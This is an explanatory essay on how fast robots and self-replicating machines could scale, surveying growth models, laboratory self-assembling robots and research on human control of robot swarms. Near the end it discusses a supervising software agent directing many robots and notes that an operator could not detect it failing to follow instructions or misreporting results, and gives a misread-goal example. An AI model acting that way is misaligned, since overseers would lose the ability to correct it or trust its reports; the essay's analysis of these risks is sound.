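Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far more optimistic. He argues that once humanoids can replace human manual workers, converting car plants and other factories could bring production to a billion a year within five years. He bases this on the amount of material that the car industry already handles. But planetary reducers are scarcer than steel and plastic. At six per robot, a billion humanoids a year would need 2,000 times as many reducers as the world now makes, so reducer production would have to double eleven times in five years.

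### How this compares with doubling every year

Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years means doubling production every nine to twelve months. Reaching 5 to 10 million in the same period means doubling it every six to eight months. So human-run factories could already match or beat the doubling time of about a year that Forethought estimates for automated industry.

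But the two numbers measure different things. Production of humanoid robots can grow quickly, as smartphone production did, because a much larger economy supplies the manufacturers. An industrial explosion requires that economy's steelworks and power stations to double as well.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the case that they could. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, together with data on the equipment each one needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, sets out the same calculation in more detail. For a single industry that makes everything it uses, it comes down to:

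growth rate = (yearly output − materials used up − replacements for worn-out equipment) ÷ equipment needed

An industry with $80 of equipment might make $100 of goods a year. If it uses $45 of those goods as materials and $10 to replace worn-out equipment, it can add $45 of new equipment. It then grows at 56% a year and doubles in about 1.2 years. The full calculation finds the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together.

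With factories working their present hours and robots doing all the work, the series also estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years. Costlier mining and energy raise that to 1.4 years, and construction delays raise it to 1.5. If people consume part of the output, as economists would normally expect, the doubling time becomes three years. Running every plant around the clock cuts the 1.5-year figure to 1.2 years and the three-year figure to 2.2. A later part of the series argues that production methods chosen to suit robots could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. These estimates don't independently support Forethought's, since Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its main method.

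The one-year rate also applies only to an economy that already produces the right mix of goods. Machinery is about 1% of US output today and would be 17% in the fastest-growing version of the economy. Binder expects electricity production to double about four years after full automation and again two years later. Even the first doubling would be faster than China's record.

The two approaches give similar numbers of robots for the first few years. In the series' model of the transition, the robot population passes 20 million after about four years if plants run around the clock, which is roughly in line with Epoch's more ambitious projections.

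They differ in whether they assume robots can do the work in every industry that supplies a robot factory, including mines, power stations and building sites. If people still have to do that work, the supply of workers continues to limit growth. Binder thinks this limit is why the United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces instead of investing it in more factories. With robot workers, the country could invest far more.

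Robot production might grow quickly even without complete automation. Binder argues that if people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. The series estimates that about a third of the work in a self-reproducing economy requires movement and dexterity. Jobs in maintenance, repair and installation, which are among the hardest to automate, make up 18% of that third, or 6% of all the work. If people were needed only for those jobs, the same argument would allow roughly 17-fold growth, or about four doublings. The argument assumes that people can quickly learn their new jobs, for example that office workers can learn to repair turbines.

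Binder's method can also miss a shortage of one small part, such as a reducer, because its tables cover whole industries and include the part in the total for machinery. Readers of the series raised the same problem with advanced chips, whose production takes a long time to scale up however much money is available. The author doubts that chips would hold back growth but had not investigated them in detail. Epoch's count of parts is better at finding such shortages, though it covers only the parts of today's robots.

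### The energy payback limit

If a factory runs on its own solar panels, their energy payback time also limits how fast it can grow. This is the time a panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it, which the forum engineer estimates at about a year. It's shorter in sunny places, because a panel that gets twice as much sunlight generates that energy in half the time.

If solar panels with an energy payback time of one year used all their output to make more panels, and each new panel started work immediately, their number would grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year and double about every eight months (ln 2, or 0.69, years). A three-month delay between making each panel and switching it on would lengthen the doubling time to about ten months.

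The panels also have to power the manufacture of everything that doubles with them, such as batteries, robots, factories and mining equipment. What counts is therefore the payback time of the whole system:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy needed to make the whole system ÷ energy its panels generate in a year

If everything else takes as much energy to make as the panels do, the payback time is two years and the system can't double in less than about 1.4 years. If it also sends a quarter of its electricity to outside users, the minimum rises to about 1.8 years. A system that saved up its energy and then built its copy all at once would need the full payback time to double.

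*The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar result using costs instead of energy. With solar panels, four hours of battery storage and the prices expected for 2030, its modeled economy doubles in about 1.5 years, compared with 1.4 years on nuclear power and 0.9 years on fossil fuels. The solar doubling time is probably too short, since the author agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough.

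Better management could shorten the payback time by only a limited amount, because the best factories already make iron and aluminium with about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, a ratio that has barely changed in decades. Panels that need less material or capture more sunlight would help more. Duckweed also runs on sunlight and grows much faster, which shows that the limit comes from today's panels and materials rather than from sunlight.

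An industry can avoid the limit for a while by buying power from the existing grid. It could also burn coal and gas, which would last for several doublings but badly damage the climate.

### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful measurement would be the hours of human work per robot. RoboFab's plan for 500 staff to build 10,000 robots a year implies about 100 hours per robot, if each person works 2,000 hours a year. Epoch's ten million humanoids would take 16 to 24 hours each if their factories were staffed like car plants. Both figures leave out suppliers' work, which is probably most of the total. An industry can double its output without hiring anyone only if the total hours per robot fall by half. If they fall by a tenth with each doubling, the industry still needs 80% more workers each time.

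It would also help to know how many new robots are used to make machines and parts. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes plans by Tesla and Figure for production lines that use robots. A few robots carrying boxes on such a line would add little to growth, much less than robots that repaired the machines in a reducer factory.

The time from ordering a factory to running it matters most at the start, when no capacity exists and a delay of two years instead of eight months postpones everything. It has less effect on the long-run growth rate. In the series' calculations, with equipment that arrives within weeks and plants that run around the clock, extending construction from six months to two years lengthens the doubling time from about 12 months to 14. The effect is small because builders spend the money gradually, so the average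 part of a factory sits idle for only half the construction time. Delays in delivering specialised machines would add to this idle time.

Electricity production would help settle the dispute better than robot counts alone, because nearly every industry needs electricity and its supply is slow to expand. People could build tens of millions of humanoids without any industrial explosion. But if electricity production began to double every two years, robots would almost certainly be doing much of the building.

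## What self-assembling modules and microrobots have done

The robots in those projections come off production lines that people run. Several university laboratories have instead built machines that assemble other machines or join together into larger ones. A few of these machines make working copies of themselves, but only from ready-made parts.

### Cubes, shapes and frog cells

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots built from cubes, each a small robotic module. A robot made of these cubes could build a copy of itself from more cubes. With enough cubes, the copy could in principle do the same, so this was self-replication. But the robot only had to arrange the cubes, which were supplied as finished modules.

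Such modules are hard to supply in bulk. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues point out in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022) that complex individual modules can keep a system from growing large.

Other groups have worked with many robots at once without trying to make them replicate. In 2014 Rubenstein and colleagues got about a thousand small robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes. *Journal paper published in Nature Communications*, from the University of Sheffield, describes a later experiment in which 50 ground robots formed the letters of the word "ROBOT" one after another. Both are cases of self-assembly, so they are evidence about how well large groups can coordinate, but not about how fast a population of machines could grow.

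Xenobots, which are clusters of living cells from frog embryos, can make new xenobots. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) describe placing xenobots among loose frog cells. As the xenobots moved, they pushed the loose cells together into new clusters that looked and moved like the originals. This ability appeared within days, without selective breeding or genetic modification.

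Left to themselves, the clusters soon lose the ability to replicate. The team used an AI program to search for a better parent, and it found a C shape like Pac-Man, which the researchers had to sculpt by hand. According to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, these parents produced four generations of offspring. But the new clusters are balls, so they don't inherit the shape that made their parents good at gathering cells, whereas von Neumann's machine would pass its whole design on to its offspring.

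The researchers don't agree on whether a xenobot is a robot. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, three of them define "robot" in different ways, and a fourth avoids the word. A xenobot starts with far better parts than any machine, because a living cell already supplies its own power and makes its own chemicals. Xenobots stop replicating when the dish runs out of loose cells.

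### Robots that build with their own blocks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have spent years on robots made from the same set of building blocks as the structures they build. They call the blocks voxels, by analogy with pixels. In the 2022 version, a voxel was a hollow frame about ten centimetres across that weighed 65 grams and could pass power and data to its neighbours. A robot was a short chain of voxels and motors with a gripper at each end, and it crawled over the structure like an inchworm. Because the blocks formed a regular lattice, the robot could find its place by gripping the next block, without elaborate sensors.

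A robot of this kind could use new blocks to extend the structure, build another robot of the same size or build a bigger one, Abdel-Rahman told MIT News in *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures*. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues calculated when making more robots would be worthwhile. A single robot building a solid cube n blocks long on each side, carrying one block at a time, has to place n³ blocks. The average trip gets longer in proportion to n, so the total time grows roughly as n⁴. Doubling the side makes the job take about 16 times as long.

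If the robots first copy themselves until there are n of them, doubling the side length makes the job take only eight times as long. If they also build larger robots that can carry many blocks per trip, the factor falls to four. These results assume that an automatic feeder supplies the blocks. The larger robots exist only as concept drawings.

The hardware that went with these calculations could not copy itself, despite the paper's title. The magnetic joints between the robot's modules were too weak. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the MIT centre where the work was done, told MIT News that the team was "almost — but not quite" at the point where one robot could make another that walked away. He thought a fully autonomous system was years off.

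The group managed the copying step in 2024, after replacing the magnets with solder. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, describe how one robot built a second:

1. A person puts a module in a fixed spot, and the robot picks it up and stacks it on the unfinished robot. Magnets and shaped edges pull it into line.
2. The unfinished robot heats the new joint until the solder melts. Once the solder has cooled, it holds the modules together and carries power and signals between them.
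3. When the builder can no longer reach the top of the stack, the unfinished robot bends so that the next joint comes within reach.

Each robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A joint takes about six minutes to melt and cool, so the seven joints alone take about 42 minutes. People had to wire the new robot to a power supply, and a central computer planned the movements. The two robots then worked together on a small beam. The demonstration stopped at two robots, though the second could presumably have built a third, since it was the same kind of machine as the first.

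If every robot could build another in an hour, one robot would become 1,024 in ten hours. At eight modules per robot, someone would have to supply 8,184 modules in that time, more than half of them in the last hour.

The robots were also unreliable. When Smith and colleagues walked one back and forth along a beam, 7.1% of its movements failed, mainly because it could not detect a bad step. If failures are independent, the robot has slightly less than an even chance of making ten movements in a row without a failure. A simple contact switch in each foot might prevent many of these failures.

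In 2025 the group built larger structures but did not repeat the copying. In *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025) used two robots to build a small bench that could hold two people. People fed the robots 3D-printed plastic blocks, the largest of which combined 16 voxels. With these largest blocks, a robot could build a cube in four placements instead of 64. The team designed the robots so that one might eventually assemble another, but did not demonstrate this.

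One of the new robots can build about 13 times as much volume per minute as the 2024 robot, or roughly one 16-voxel block a minute. Much of the gain comes from giving the robots bigger pieces, so that more of the work is already done by the printers. This is sensible for building benches but is a step away from self-replication, because a machine scores higher on Chirikjian's measure when it starts from simpler parts.

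In the 2022 paper, a central computer plans the robots' routes, and the robots communicate with it only when they return to collect another block. The paper calls them a swarm, but they do not coordinate among themselves as a flock does.

### Robots that grow by adding parts

A group at Columbia University has built a simpler module called a Truss Link, a bar that can lengthen and shorten (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, *Robot Metabolism*, 2024). It is 28 centimetres long when contracted and 43 when extended, and has a magnet at each end that swivels to attract other links from almost any angle. The materials for each link cost more than $200.

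A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, the group started with six loose links and left a seventh further down a sloping track. Three links joined into a triangle and three into a star, then the triangle connected to the star. This flat shape crawled off a ledge and folded up against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

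In the study's best-known result, the tetrahedron moved down a 10-degree slope 66.5% faster with the stick, at about 3.0 millimetres a second instead of 1.8. The robot with the stick covered about a quarter less ground per step, but took a step every 16 seconds instead of every 36. Its progress varied widely, with a standard deviation three-quarters of the average. The measurements exclude any stretches where a robot got stuck or crawled off the track.

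A person at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments, either directly or by starting a pre-programmed movement. Folding the tetrahedron was still difficult. The operator and the team made 37 attempts while adjusting the track, and they first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment.

To see whether the shapes could form by chance, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, in which the links moved at random. The flat shape of six links formed in 44.3% of the runs, but a tetrahedron formed in none. They argue that one would form eventually, so links could grow even by acting randomly. That may be true, but after 2,000 runs without one, the chance per run is probably below about 0.15%. A controller that could sense where the links are would be a much more plausible way to replace the operator.

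In the experiment closest to reproduction, a finished tetrahedron with its walking stick stood on a platform and reached down through a slot to lift one corner of a flat group of six links, which then closed up into a new tetrahedron. The new robot crawled away about ten minutes after the start. Once the team had settled on a setup, this worked in three of ten attempts. The new tetrahedron had no stick, so it would have needed a seventh link before it could help another form in the same way.

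The paper's subtitle refers to machines that "grow by consuming other machines", where "consuming" means attaching a compatible link. Unlike the machines in grey goo scenarios, the robot can't break down a car or a laptop for parts. It can't repair a broken link either. It can only drop a dead link and pick up a new one, which the group also demonstrated.

### A robot smaller than a grain of salt

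In December 2025 the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and the University of Michigan announced a microrobot with an onboard computer. In *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute*, Lassiter, Lee and colleagues (2025) give its size as 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres, roughly that of a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. They report that its volume is one ten-thousandth that of the smallest earlier digitally programmable robot.

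The robot runs on light. According to University of Michigan's *World’s smallest programmable robots perform tasks*, solar cells take up most of its body but provide only about 100 nanowatts (billionths of a watt), 60 of which power its movement. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) puts the total at 75 nanowatts, compared with over 100,000 times as much for a smartwatch.

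The robot swims without any moving parts. Four platinum electrodes pass a small current through the surrounding liquid. The current moves ions, which are charged particles, and the ions drag the liquid along. The resulting flow carries the robot. Each electrode can be positive or negative, which gives 16 combinations. Two of them do nothing, because all four electrodes have the same charge. The other 14 make the robot go straight, follow an arc or turn on the spot.

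The robot is very slow, typically moving 3 to 5 micrometres a second. At that speed it takes more than a minute to travel its own length and 33 to 56 minutes to cover a centimetre. A full turn takes between 20 minutes and an hour. Penn Engineering mentions speeds of up to one body length a second, but this may refer to the team's earlier robots, which used the same kind of propulsion at a higher voltage and reached nearly a millimetre a second. Lassiter and colleagues think better circuits could make the new robot up to ten times faster.

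The argument that small machines work quickly assumes that a machine's parts keep moving at the same speed as it shrinks. Freitas, for example, assumed an arm tip that moves at a centimetre a second, at least 2,000 times as fast as this robot swims. The comparison doesn't refute him, because a swimming body is different from a molecular arm, but it shows that a real machine can lose far more speed to a shortage of power than it gains from being small.

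The robot's memory holds only about 500 bits. The dense memory in ordinary chips would leak too much power, so the robot uses larger circuits that leak less. This limits a program to 32 instructions, so the designers created single commands for whole actions, such as measuring the temperature or moving for a set number of cycles.

Operators program the robot with a second light. The light flashes a passcode, and the robot then stores the flashes that follow as instructions. One passcode works for every robot and another only for robots of a particular type, so an operator can give different groups different programs. Once programmed, the robot can run on its own clock without further commands.

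The robot's sensors measure temperature to within about 0.2 or 0.3°C. In one test, its program compared each reading with the one before. If the water had become cooler, the robot swam in an arc to find warmer water, and if it had become warmer, the robot turned on the spot. When the researchers cooled the area around it, the robot moved off until it found warmer water. In another test, the robot reported its readings as a coded pattern of wiggles, which the researchers filmed through a microscope and decoded.

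The robots cannot send messages to one another. A central controller could pass information between them by light, but Lassiter and colleagues tested most of the robots one at a time. Penn Engineering says that the robots can travel in coordinated groups, like a school of fish, but a group that follows signals from a lamp is still under central control.

The robots also cannot build anything, since they have no arm or gripper. They start as commercial computer chips from a semiconductor plant. The researchers thin the chips, add the electrodes and etch away the silicon between the robots, and more than half of the robots usually survive this process. Each robot now costs less than a dollar, and the widely reported price of a penny is an estimate for mass production. In the experiments, the robots swam in plastic dishes of purified water with a little hydrogen peroxide. They also work in some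 other simple liquids and remain usable for several months, but nobody has shown that they could survive in a pond or a bloodstream.

The microrobot is tiny for a robot but far larger than a molecular machine. A piece of silicon its size contains well over 100 million times as many atoms as the replicator Drexler sketched in 1986.

### From assembly to manufacture

The table covers only the hardware and living systems that researchers have built, leaving out simulations.

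| System | What people supplied | What it did | Could the result copy itself? | What it cannot make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube robots, 2005 | Robotic cubes | Made another robot from cubes | In principle, with more cubes | The cubes |
| Kilobots, 2014 | About 1,000 finished robots | Moved into shapes | It made no copies | Robots |
| Xenobots, 2021 | Living frog cells | Gathered loose cells into new clusters | Yes, for a few generations | The loose cells |
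| MIT robot, 2024 | Eight modules, power and a movement plan | Built a second robot, with about 42 minutes of soldering | Probably, but nobody tried it | Motors, circuit boards, frames |
| MIT robots, 2025 | Two finished robots and printed blocks | Built a bench | They made no copies | Blocks, robots |
| Truss Links | Finished links and a human operator | Formed a tetrahedron, which helped to form another in about ten minutes | Only with an extra link and an operator | Links |
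| Penn–Michigan microrobot | Finished robots, light and prepared liquid | Swam, measured temperature and reported it | It made no copies | Anything |

The 2024 MIT robot comes closest to the first stage of the 1980 lunar plan, in which a computer with robot arms would assemble a copy of itself from large ready-made pieces. It falls short because its central computer doesn't copy itself and people hand it the modules. None of these systems has begun the second stage, in which the machine would build from separate motors, chips and bearings.

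Some of the work that people still do in these experiments looks fairly easy to automate. A conveyor belt could deliver the modules, as the MIT group suggests, and better software could replace the person at the keyboard in Columbia's experiment. A robot could then assemble copies without help as long as the modules kept coming. The total human work might hardly change, though, because people would still have to run the factories that make the modules.

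Making the modules is harder than assembling them because it demands more precision. The MIT blocks slide into place even if the robot drops them several centimetres off target, and Columbia's magnets turn to face each other, so an imprecise robot can build an accurate structure. Smith and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that the accuracy of such a structure depends mainly on how well the parts were made, and much less on the machine that assembles them.

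A machine that makes its own parts has to make them very accurately. The gears in a robot's joints need tolerances of micrometres, and the microrobot's circuits have features tens of nanometres wide. Progress in snapping modules together is therefore weak evidence of how soon robots could make the modules. A robot that cut its own gears or wound its own motors from plain metal would be better evidence, even if it took a month.

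## How people direct swarms, and where direction fails

A person at a keyboard moved Columbia's Truss Links one command at a time. That is practical for seven links but not for thousands, and there are two views of how human control changes as swarms grow.

On one view, the lack of a central controller makes a swarm both robust and hard to command. The swarm keeps working when some of its members fail, but its operator has no single controller to give orders to. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), point out that it is usually hard to work out which rules for individual robots will produce a desired group behaviour.

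The other view is that people can command a swarm well if they set goals for the group and let software control the individual robots. Decentralisation then makes the operator's job easier, because the robots avoid collisions and keep their spacing without help.

### Steering robots one at a time

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can direct effectively at once. Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and can then safely work alone for 60 seconds. In those 60 seconds the operator can attend to six other robots before returning to the first, so one person can manage seven. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (2016), write the calculation like this:

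fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + observation time) + 1

Neglect time is how long the robot can work alone before its errors grow too large. Observation time is how long the operator takes to find out what the robot is doing, and interaction time is how long the operator takes to correct it. In the example, observation and interaction time add up to 10 seconds.

Running 1,000 robots takes 143 operators if each manages seven. If each robot needed half as much attention, or could work alone for twice as long, one operator could manage 13, but the number of operators would still rise in proportion to the number of robots. In 2013 Kolling and colleagues put the practical limit at tens of robots per operator, even with good software for mapping and route planning.

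According to *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a 2015 survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues, an operator's effort rises in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, for example by searching separate areas. It rises faster if the operator also has to stop the robots from interfering with one another, as when several of them push the same box. Doubling the number of robots from seven to fourteen raises the number of pairs that could get in each other's way from 21 to 91.

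But the operator's effort need not rise with the number of robots if the robots coordinate themselves. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for ten robots as for ten thousand. Complicated missions, though, usually require the operator to split the swarm into groups with different jobs. The fan-out formula then applies to groups instead of robots, as long as the groups don't interfere with one another.

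### Ways to command a whole group

The simplest method is for the operator to switch the swarm between a library of behaviours, such as gathering, spreading out and flocking. To do this well, the operator has to predict what each behaviour will lead to. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe in their survey, people looked at a simulated swarm scattered among obstacles and chose whether it should spread out or gather to cover the most ground. They were right about 60% of the time at first, when guessing would have given 50%, and 80% of the time by the end of 50 trials.

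An operator can also steer a few robots and rely on the rest to follow. The other robots copy a leader's heading if they can recognise it as a leader. Otherwise, they treat it like any other neighbour, and it influences them only by shifting the average heading. In experiments, operators generally had better control with recognisable leaders, but unrecognised leaders worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors.

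How well people can direct a swarm also depends on how the leader affects its neighbours. Brown and colleagues report that a leader that attracts every robot near it makes a flock easy to steer, but it can't direct a swarm that is circling over one spot, because the robots leave the circle to follow it. A "predator" that repels robots influences each of them only briefly, because they move away so quickly, and people found it tiring to use.

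Beacons direct robots by changing their surroundings. A beacon is usually a virtual marker on a map, and any robot within its range switches to the behaviour attached to it, such as "stop" or "come here". The operator doesn't need to know where the robots are. Physical gates can direct robots in a similar way. Operators have also used virtual scent trails, modelled on those of ants, to control up to 50,000 robots in simulation.

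The last method is to change the numbers in the robots' rules. In one model of animal groups, each animal moves away from very close neighbours, lines up with those a little further off and moves towards distant ones. Changing the distances at which these three rules apply can turn a loose swarm into a rotating ring or a flock. The effects are indirect, so designers usually choose the numbers before they deploy the robots. But one simulated drone system let the operator adjust each drone's "personality", including a conformity setting that determined whether the drone followed the operator's suggestions. Its designers reported no tests with human operators.

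Kolling and colleagues compared two of these methods in an experiment with 32 people. Participants guided simulated robots around a map to find objects that appeared at random and collect information from them. One method was to select groups of robots with a mouse and give them a behaviour, and the other was to place beacons. The researchers also ran the swarm without an operator, with a simple program that made the robots wander at random and approach any object they sensed.

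With 100 robots, people averaged 779 points when they selected groups and 627 when they placed beacons, while the program averaged 847. On maps with obstacles, the program's average fell to 695, slightly below the 719 averaged by people who selected groups.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, because their robots did not approach objects automatically. To reproduce that one behaviour with beacons, an operator would have needed about 225 actions in a five-minute mission, and people gave an average of 39 instructions. Software could have handled this routine better than people did, but people adapted better than the program when obstacles made its routine less suitable. Another experiment described in the survey let operators switch between having the robots spread out by themselves and telling them where to go. The most successful operators used both.

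Larger swarms lowered people's scores. The researchers tested swarms of 50 to 200 robots, and made each robot less capable in the larger swarms so that the swarms were about equally capable overall. Across that range, human operators' scores trended down by about 120 points with group selection and 220 with beacons, while the program's score did not change significantly. Operators did not give more instructions to the larger swarms, so each instruction affected more robots, with less precision.

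### When the operator can't see the swarm's state

To direct a swarm, people have to know what it is doing. A large swarm may lack the radio capacity to report every robot's position, but a summary can be enough. In one experiment described in Kolling and colleagues' survey, operators did as well with only the swarm's centre and average direction as with the position of every robot.

A summary can also hide a failure. If half a swarm goes east and the other half goes west, its centre stays in the same place. A measure of how widely the robots are spread would show the split, but not which robots went where.

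An operator can also watch a small sample of the swarm. Brown and colleagues argue that operators can trade span, the number of robots they observe or influence, for persistence, how long they do so. In their simulated flocks of 100, software could estimate the flock's direction to within five degrees in 0.2 seconds using data from 20 robots, or in 7.2 seconds using data from two. They found the same trade-off in telling a flock from a rotating ring, where watching 2% of the robots for 20 time steps worked about as well as watching 20% for two.

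Two robots can represent a flock of 100 because the other 98 are doing nearly the same thing. An operator would learn much less from two robots in a robot industry, where one machine drives a lorry and another grinds bearings. A sample can also miss a small group of robots that have stopped following instructions. If there are 100 of them among 10,000, a random sample of 20 will miss them all about 82% of the time.

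People need time to interpret even good data from a swarm. In Brown and colleagues' pilot tests, people took so long to judge a flock's direction from the sampled robots that the researchers had the software display an estimate. An operator who relies on such an estimate will misjudge the flock's direction when the estimate is wrong.

### When orders come too late or too early

Radio delay is one reason an operator who understands a swarm perfectly may still be unable to change its behavior in time. In a simulated search, operators did worse as the delay grew, though a display that predicted the swarm's movements reduced this effect.

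Swarms are also harder to direct when a person can influence too few of the robots. Brown and colleagues asked eight people to turn simulated flocks of 100 robots, 20 times each. When they could directly influence 70 of the robots, in half of the trials, they turned the flock at an average of 4.9 degrees a second. When they could influence only 40, in the other half, the average was 3.0. As with observation, a person who can reach fewer robots needs to keep at it for longer.

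The main study tested how many flocks one person could keep on course. Each participant had four flocks and could see only one at a time. Each flock's target heading drifted at random, and participants steered by moving a marker that attracted some of the robots. A flock counted as managed if it stayed within five degrees of its target for at least half the time. The table gives the averages for 33 participants.

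| Robots in each flock that people could influence and see | Movement of the target | Predicted fan-out | Flocks managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 influenced, 20 seen | Slow | 4 | 2.9 |
| 70 influenced, 20 seen | Fast | 2 | 1.7 |
| 40 influenced, 2 seen | Slow | 2 | 1.5 |
| 40 influenced, 2 seen | Fast | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula predicted which conditions would be harder but overestimated fan-out in all of them. It assumes people observe and correct in separate steps, but they mix the two, and it leaves out the time they need to switch between flocks. In the easiest condition, one person kept about 290 robots on course, far more than anyone could steer one by one. In the hardest condition, people could not reliably manage even one flock.

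These flocks only had to get their heading right. The study therefore supports the view that people can command groups, but mainly for groups whose members all do the same simple job.

Operators can also cause trouble by acting too soon. A single robot that works independently usually strays further the longer its operator ignores it, but a swarm may do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. If an operator orders a flock to turn north, then changes the order to east when only half the robots have turned, the flock may break apart, although it would have coped with either order alone.

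Kolling and colleagues' survey describes a 2012 study by Walker and colleagues in which operators directed a swarm in a simple search for targets. Those who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between commands. This could be partly because operators who were already struggling gave more commands.

A simulation by Brown and colleagues avoids that problem, because a program acted as the operator. For 200 seconds, the program changed the headings of some of the robots in a flock of 100 to make it form a rotating ring. In many runs, the ring formed only after the program stopped. Its orders had caused robots to circle in opposite directions, and once the orders ended, the robots' own rules made them all circle the same way.

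People can learn when to wait before giving a swarm a new order. In another experiment, participants had to choose the best moment to order a swarm into a second formation while it was still moving into the first. The earliest moment was not always the best, perhaps because the first movement sometimes carried the robots to places from which they could reach the second formation faster. Participants came close to the best time with practice, and a display that gave advice based on the swarm's control rules seemed to help.

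Waiting is not always right, however. In Kolling and colleagues' information-gathering experiment, people who selected groups of robots tended to score higher when they gave more instructions, especially with 200 robots. Many of the instructions they could give, such as "stop", take effect robot by robot and don't require the whole group to settle. An emergency stop probably works this way too, at least for robots on the ground, but the robots still have to receive it.

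### When the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what robots will do if they lose contact with their operator. The robots could land, return to base, wait or carry on. Each robot needs its own rule, because it may be the only one out of contact.

Some swarms routinely lose contact with their operators. Kolling and colleagues describe ocean-monitoring robots that could exchange data with their operators only at the surface. The robots worked alone between contacts, and when contact resumed, the operators corrected errors from currents and faulty sensing. This works if errors build up slowly and a robot that goes off course does little damage.

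A single failure can also cut off many robots. In one project with 112 robots, one "gateway" robot received new software, passed it to the rest of the swarm and reported back to the operator. If such a robot breaks down and no other takes its place, the operator loses contact with the whole swarm, even if all the other robots still work.

How a swarm behaves after losing its link depends partly on its own dynamics. In Brown and colleagues' simulations, a program could turn a rotating ring of robots into a flock by attracting some of them towards a distant point, but the robots usually formed a ring again when the program stopped. If the program changed the robots' headings instead, they stayed in a flock after it stopped. A swarm that loses its link may therefore keep to its last order or return to an earlier behaviour, and designers would have to test which.

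A simulated flock that nobody steers holds together but gradually wanders off course. Brown and colleagues' measurements give roughly:

average heading error in degrees = 1.04 × √(seconds without correction)

The average error reaches 5 degrees after 23 seconds and 23 degrees after 500 seconds, when the simulations end. A swarm that can survive the loss of some of its members can also keep going without an operator.

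An operator close to the robots may not need a radio. In some experiments, robots with cameras recognised an orange glove on the operator's hand, compared what each had seen and agreed on what the gesture meant. But this works only when the robots can see the operator, and one of the main reasons to use a swarm is to send it where people can't safely go.

### Military swarms in 2026

Armed forces have a strong reason to build swarms that keep operating without a radio link, because if drones land whenever they lose contact, an enemy can ground them all by jamming their radios. But the operator can't call back a swarm that keeps operating after it loses contact.

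The British Army has a test swarm of eight drones. Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory, developed it with two industry teams and announced in September 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments. The Army is interested in uses such as surveillance and reconnaissance, and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027. In the announcement, Dstl describes the system as under "collective control" but doesn't say how many people operate it, what they decide or what the drones do if the link fails. Eight drones is close to the number that one person could steer individually in the fan-out example, so the trial is weak evidence about larger swarms.

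The United States is trying to develop software that lets one operator direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicle as a team. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Department of War announced progress on this software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, on 19 November 2026. The programme began in January as a competition with awards of up to $100 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that the rounds get harder, companies that fail a round are eliminated, and evaluators test the software live.

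The operator is meant to decide what the group should achieve, within what limits, when, and with what priorities. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that launched the competition, wants people to give these orders in plain language instead of clicking through menus, and software to turn the orders into tasks for the vehicles. The November announcement doesn't specify how many vehicles one person can direct or what the vehicles do when they lose contact. The department has promised to publish the results when the competition ends. Until then, its statements about reducing the operator's workload describe what it hopes to achieve.

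Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research on a similar arrangement for underwater vehicles. One person gives a supervising agent general guidance, and the agent divides the work, assigns roles and coordinates the team. This could remove the fan-out limit on steering, because the person instructs only one agent, however many vehicles it directs.

The same arrangement could work for a robot industry, which weakens one argument for the catastrophic scenario. People couldn't steer a million robots individually, but they would direct them through software, so the robots wouldn't necessarily escape human direction. Control would then depend on whether the supervising system followed its instructions and reported the results accurately. If it didn't, the operator would have little independent means of finding out, and might have no practical way to take over the robots one by one.

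Some decisions would still require human attention every time. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues give the example of authorising the use of weapons, where the work grows in proportion to the number of robots if the operator has to approve each release separately. At ten seconds per approval, 100 requests would take nearly 17 minutes. A commander who found that too slow could assign more operators, approve targets in batches or let the software decide. The last two options would save time by reducing how much a person judges, so an army could formally keep an operator in charge while that operator decided less and less.

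### When the goal is wrong

A swarm can also do harm when the display and radio link work properly and it follows its orders correctly. Orders are easier to give in plain language, but they leave more for the software to interpret. An order to raise a steelworks' output as quickly as possible leaves out whatever the manager took for granted, such as that the swarm shouldn't drain the town's reservoir for cooling water.

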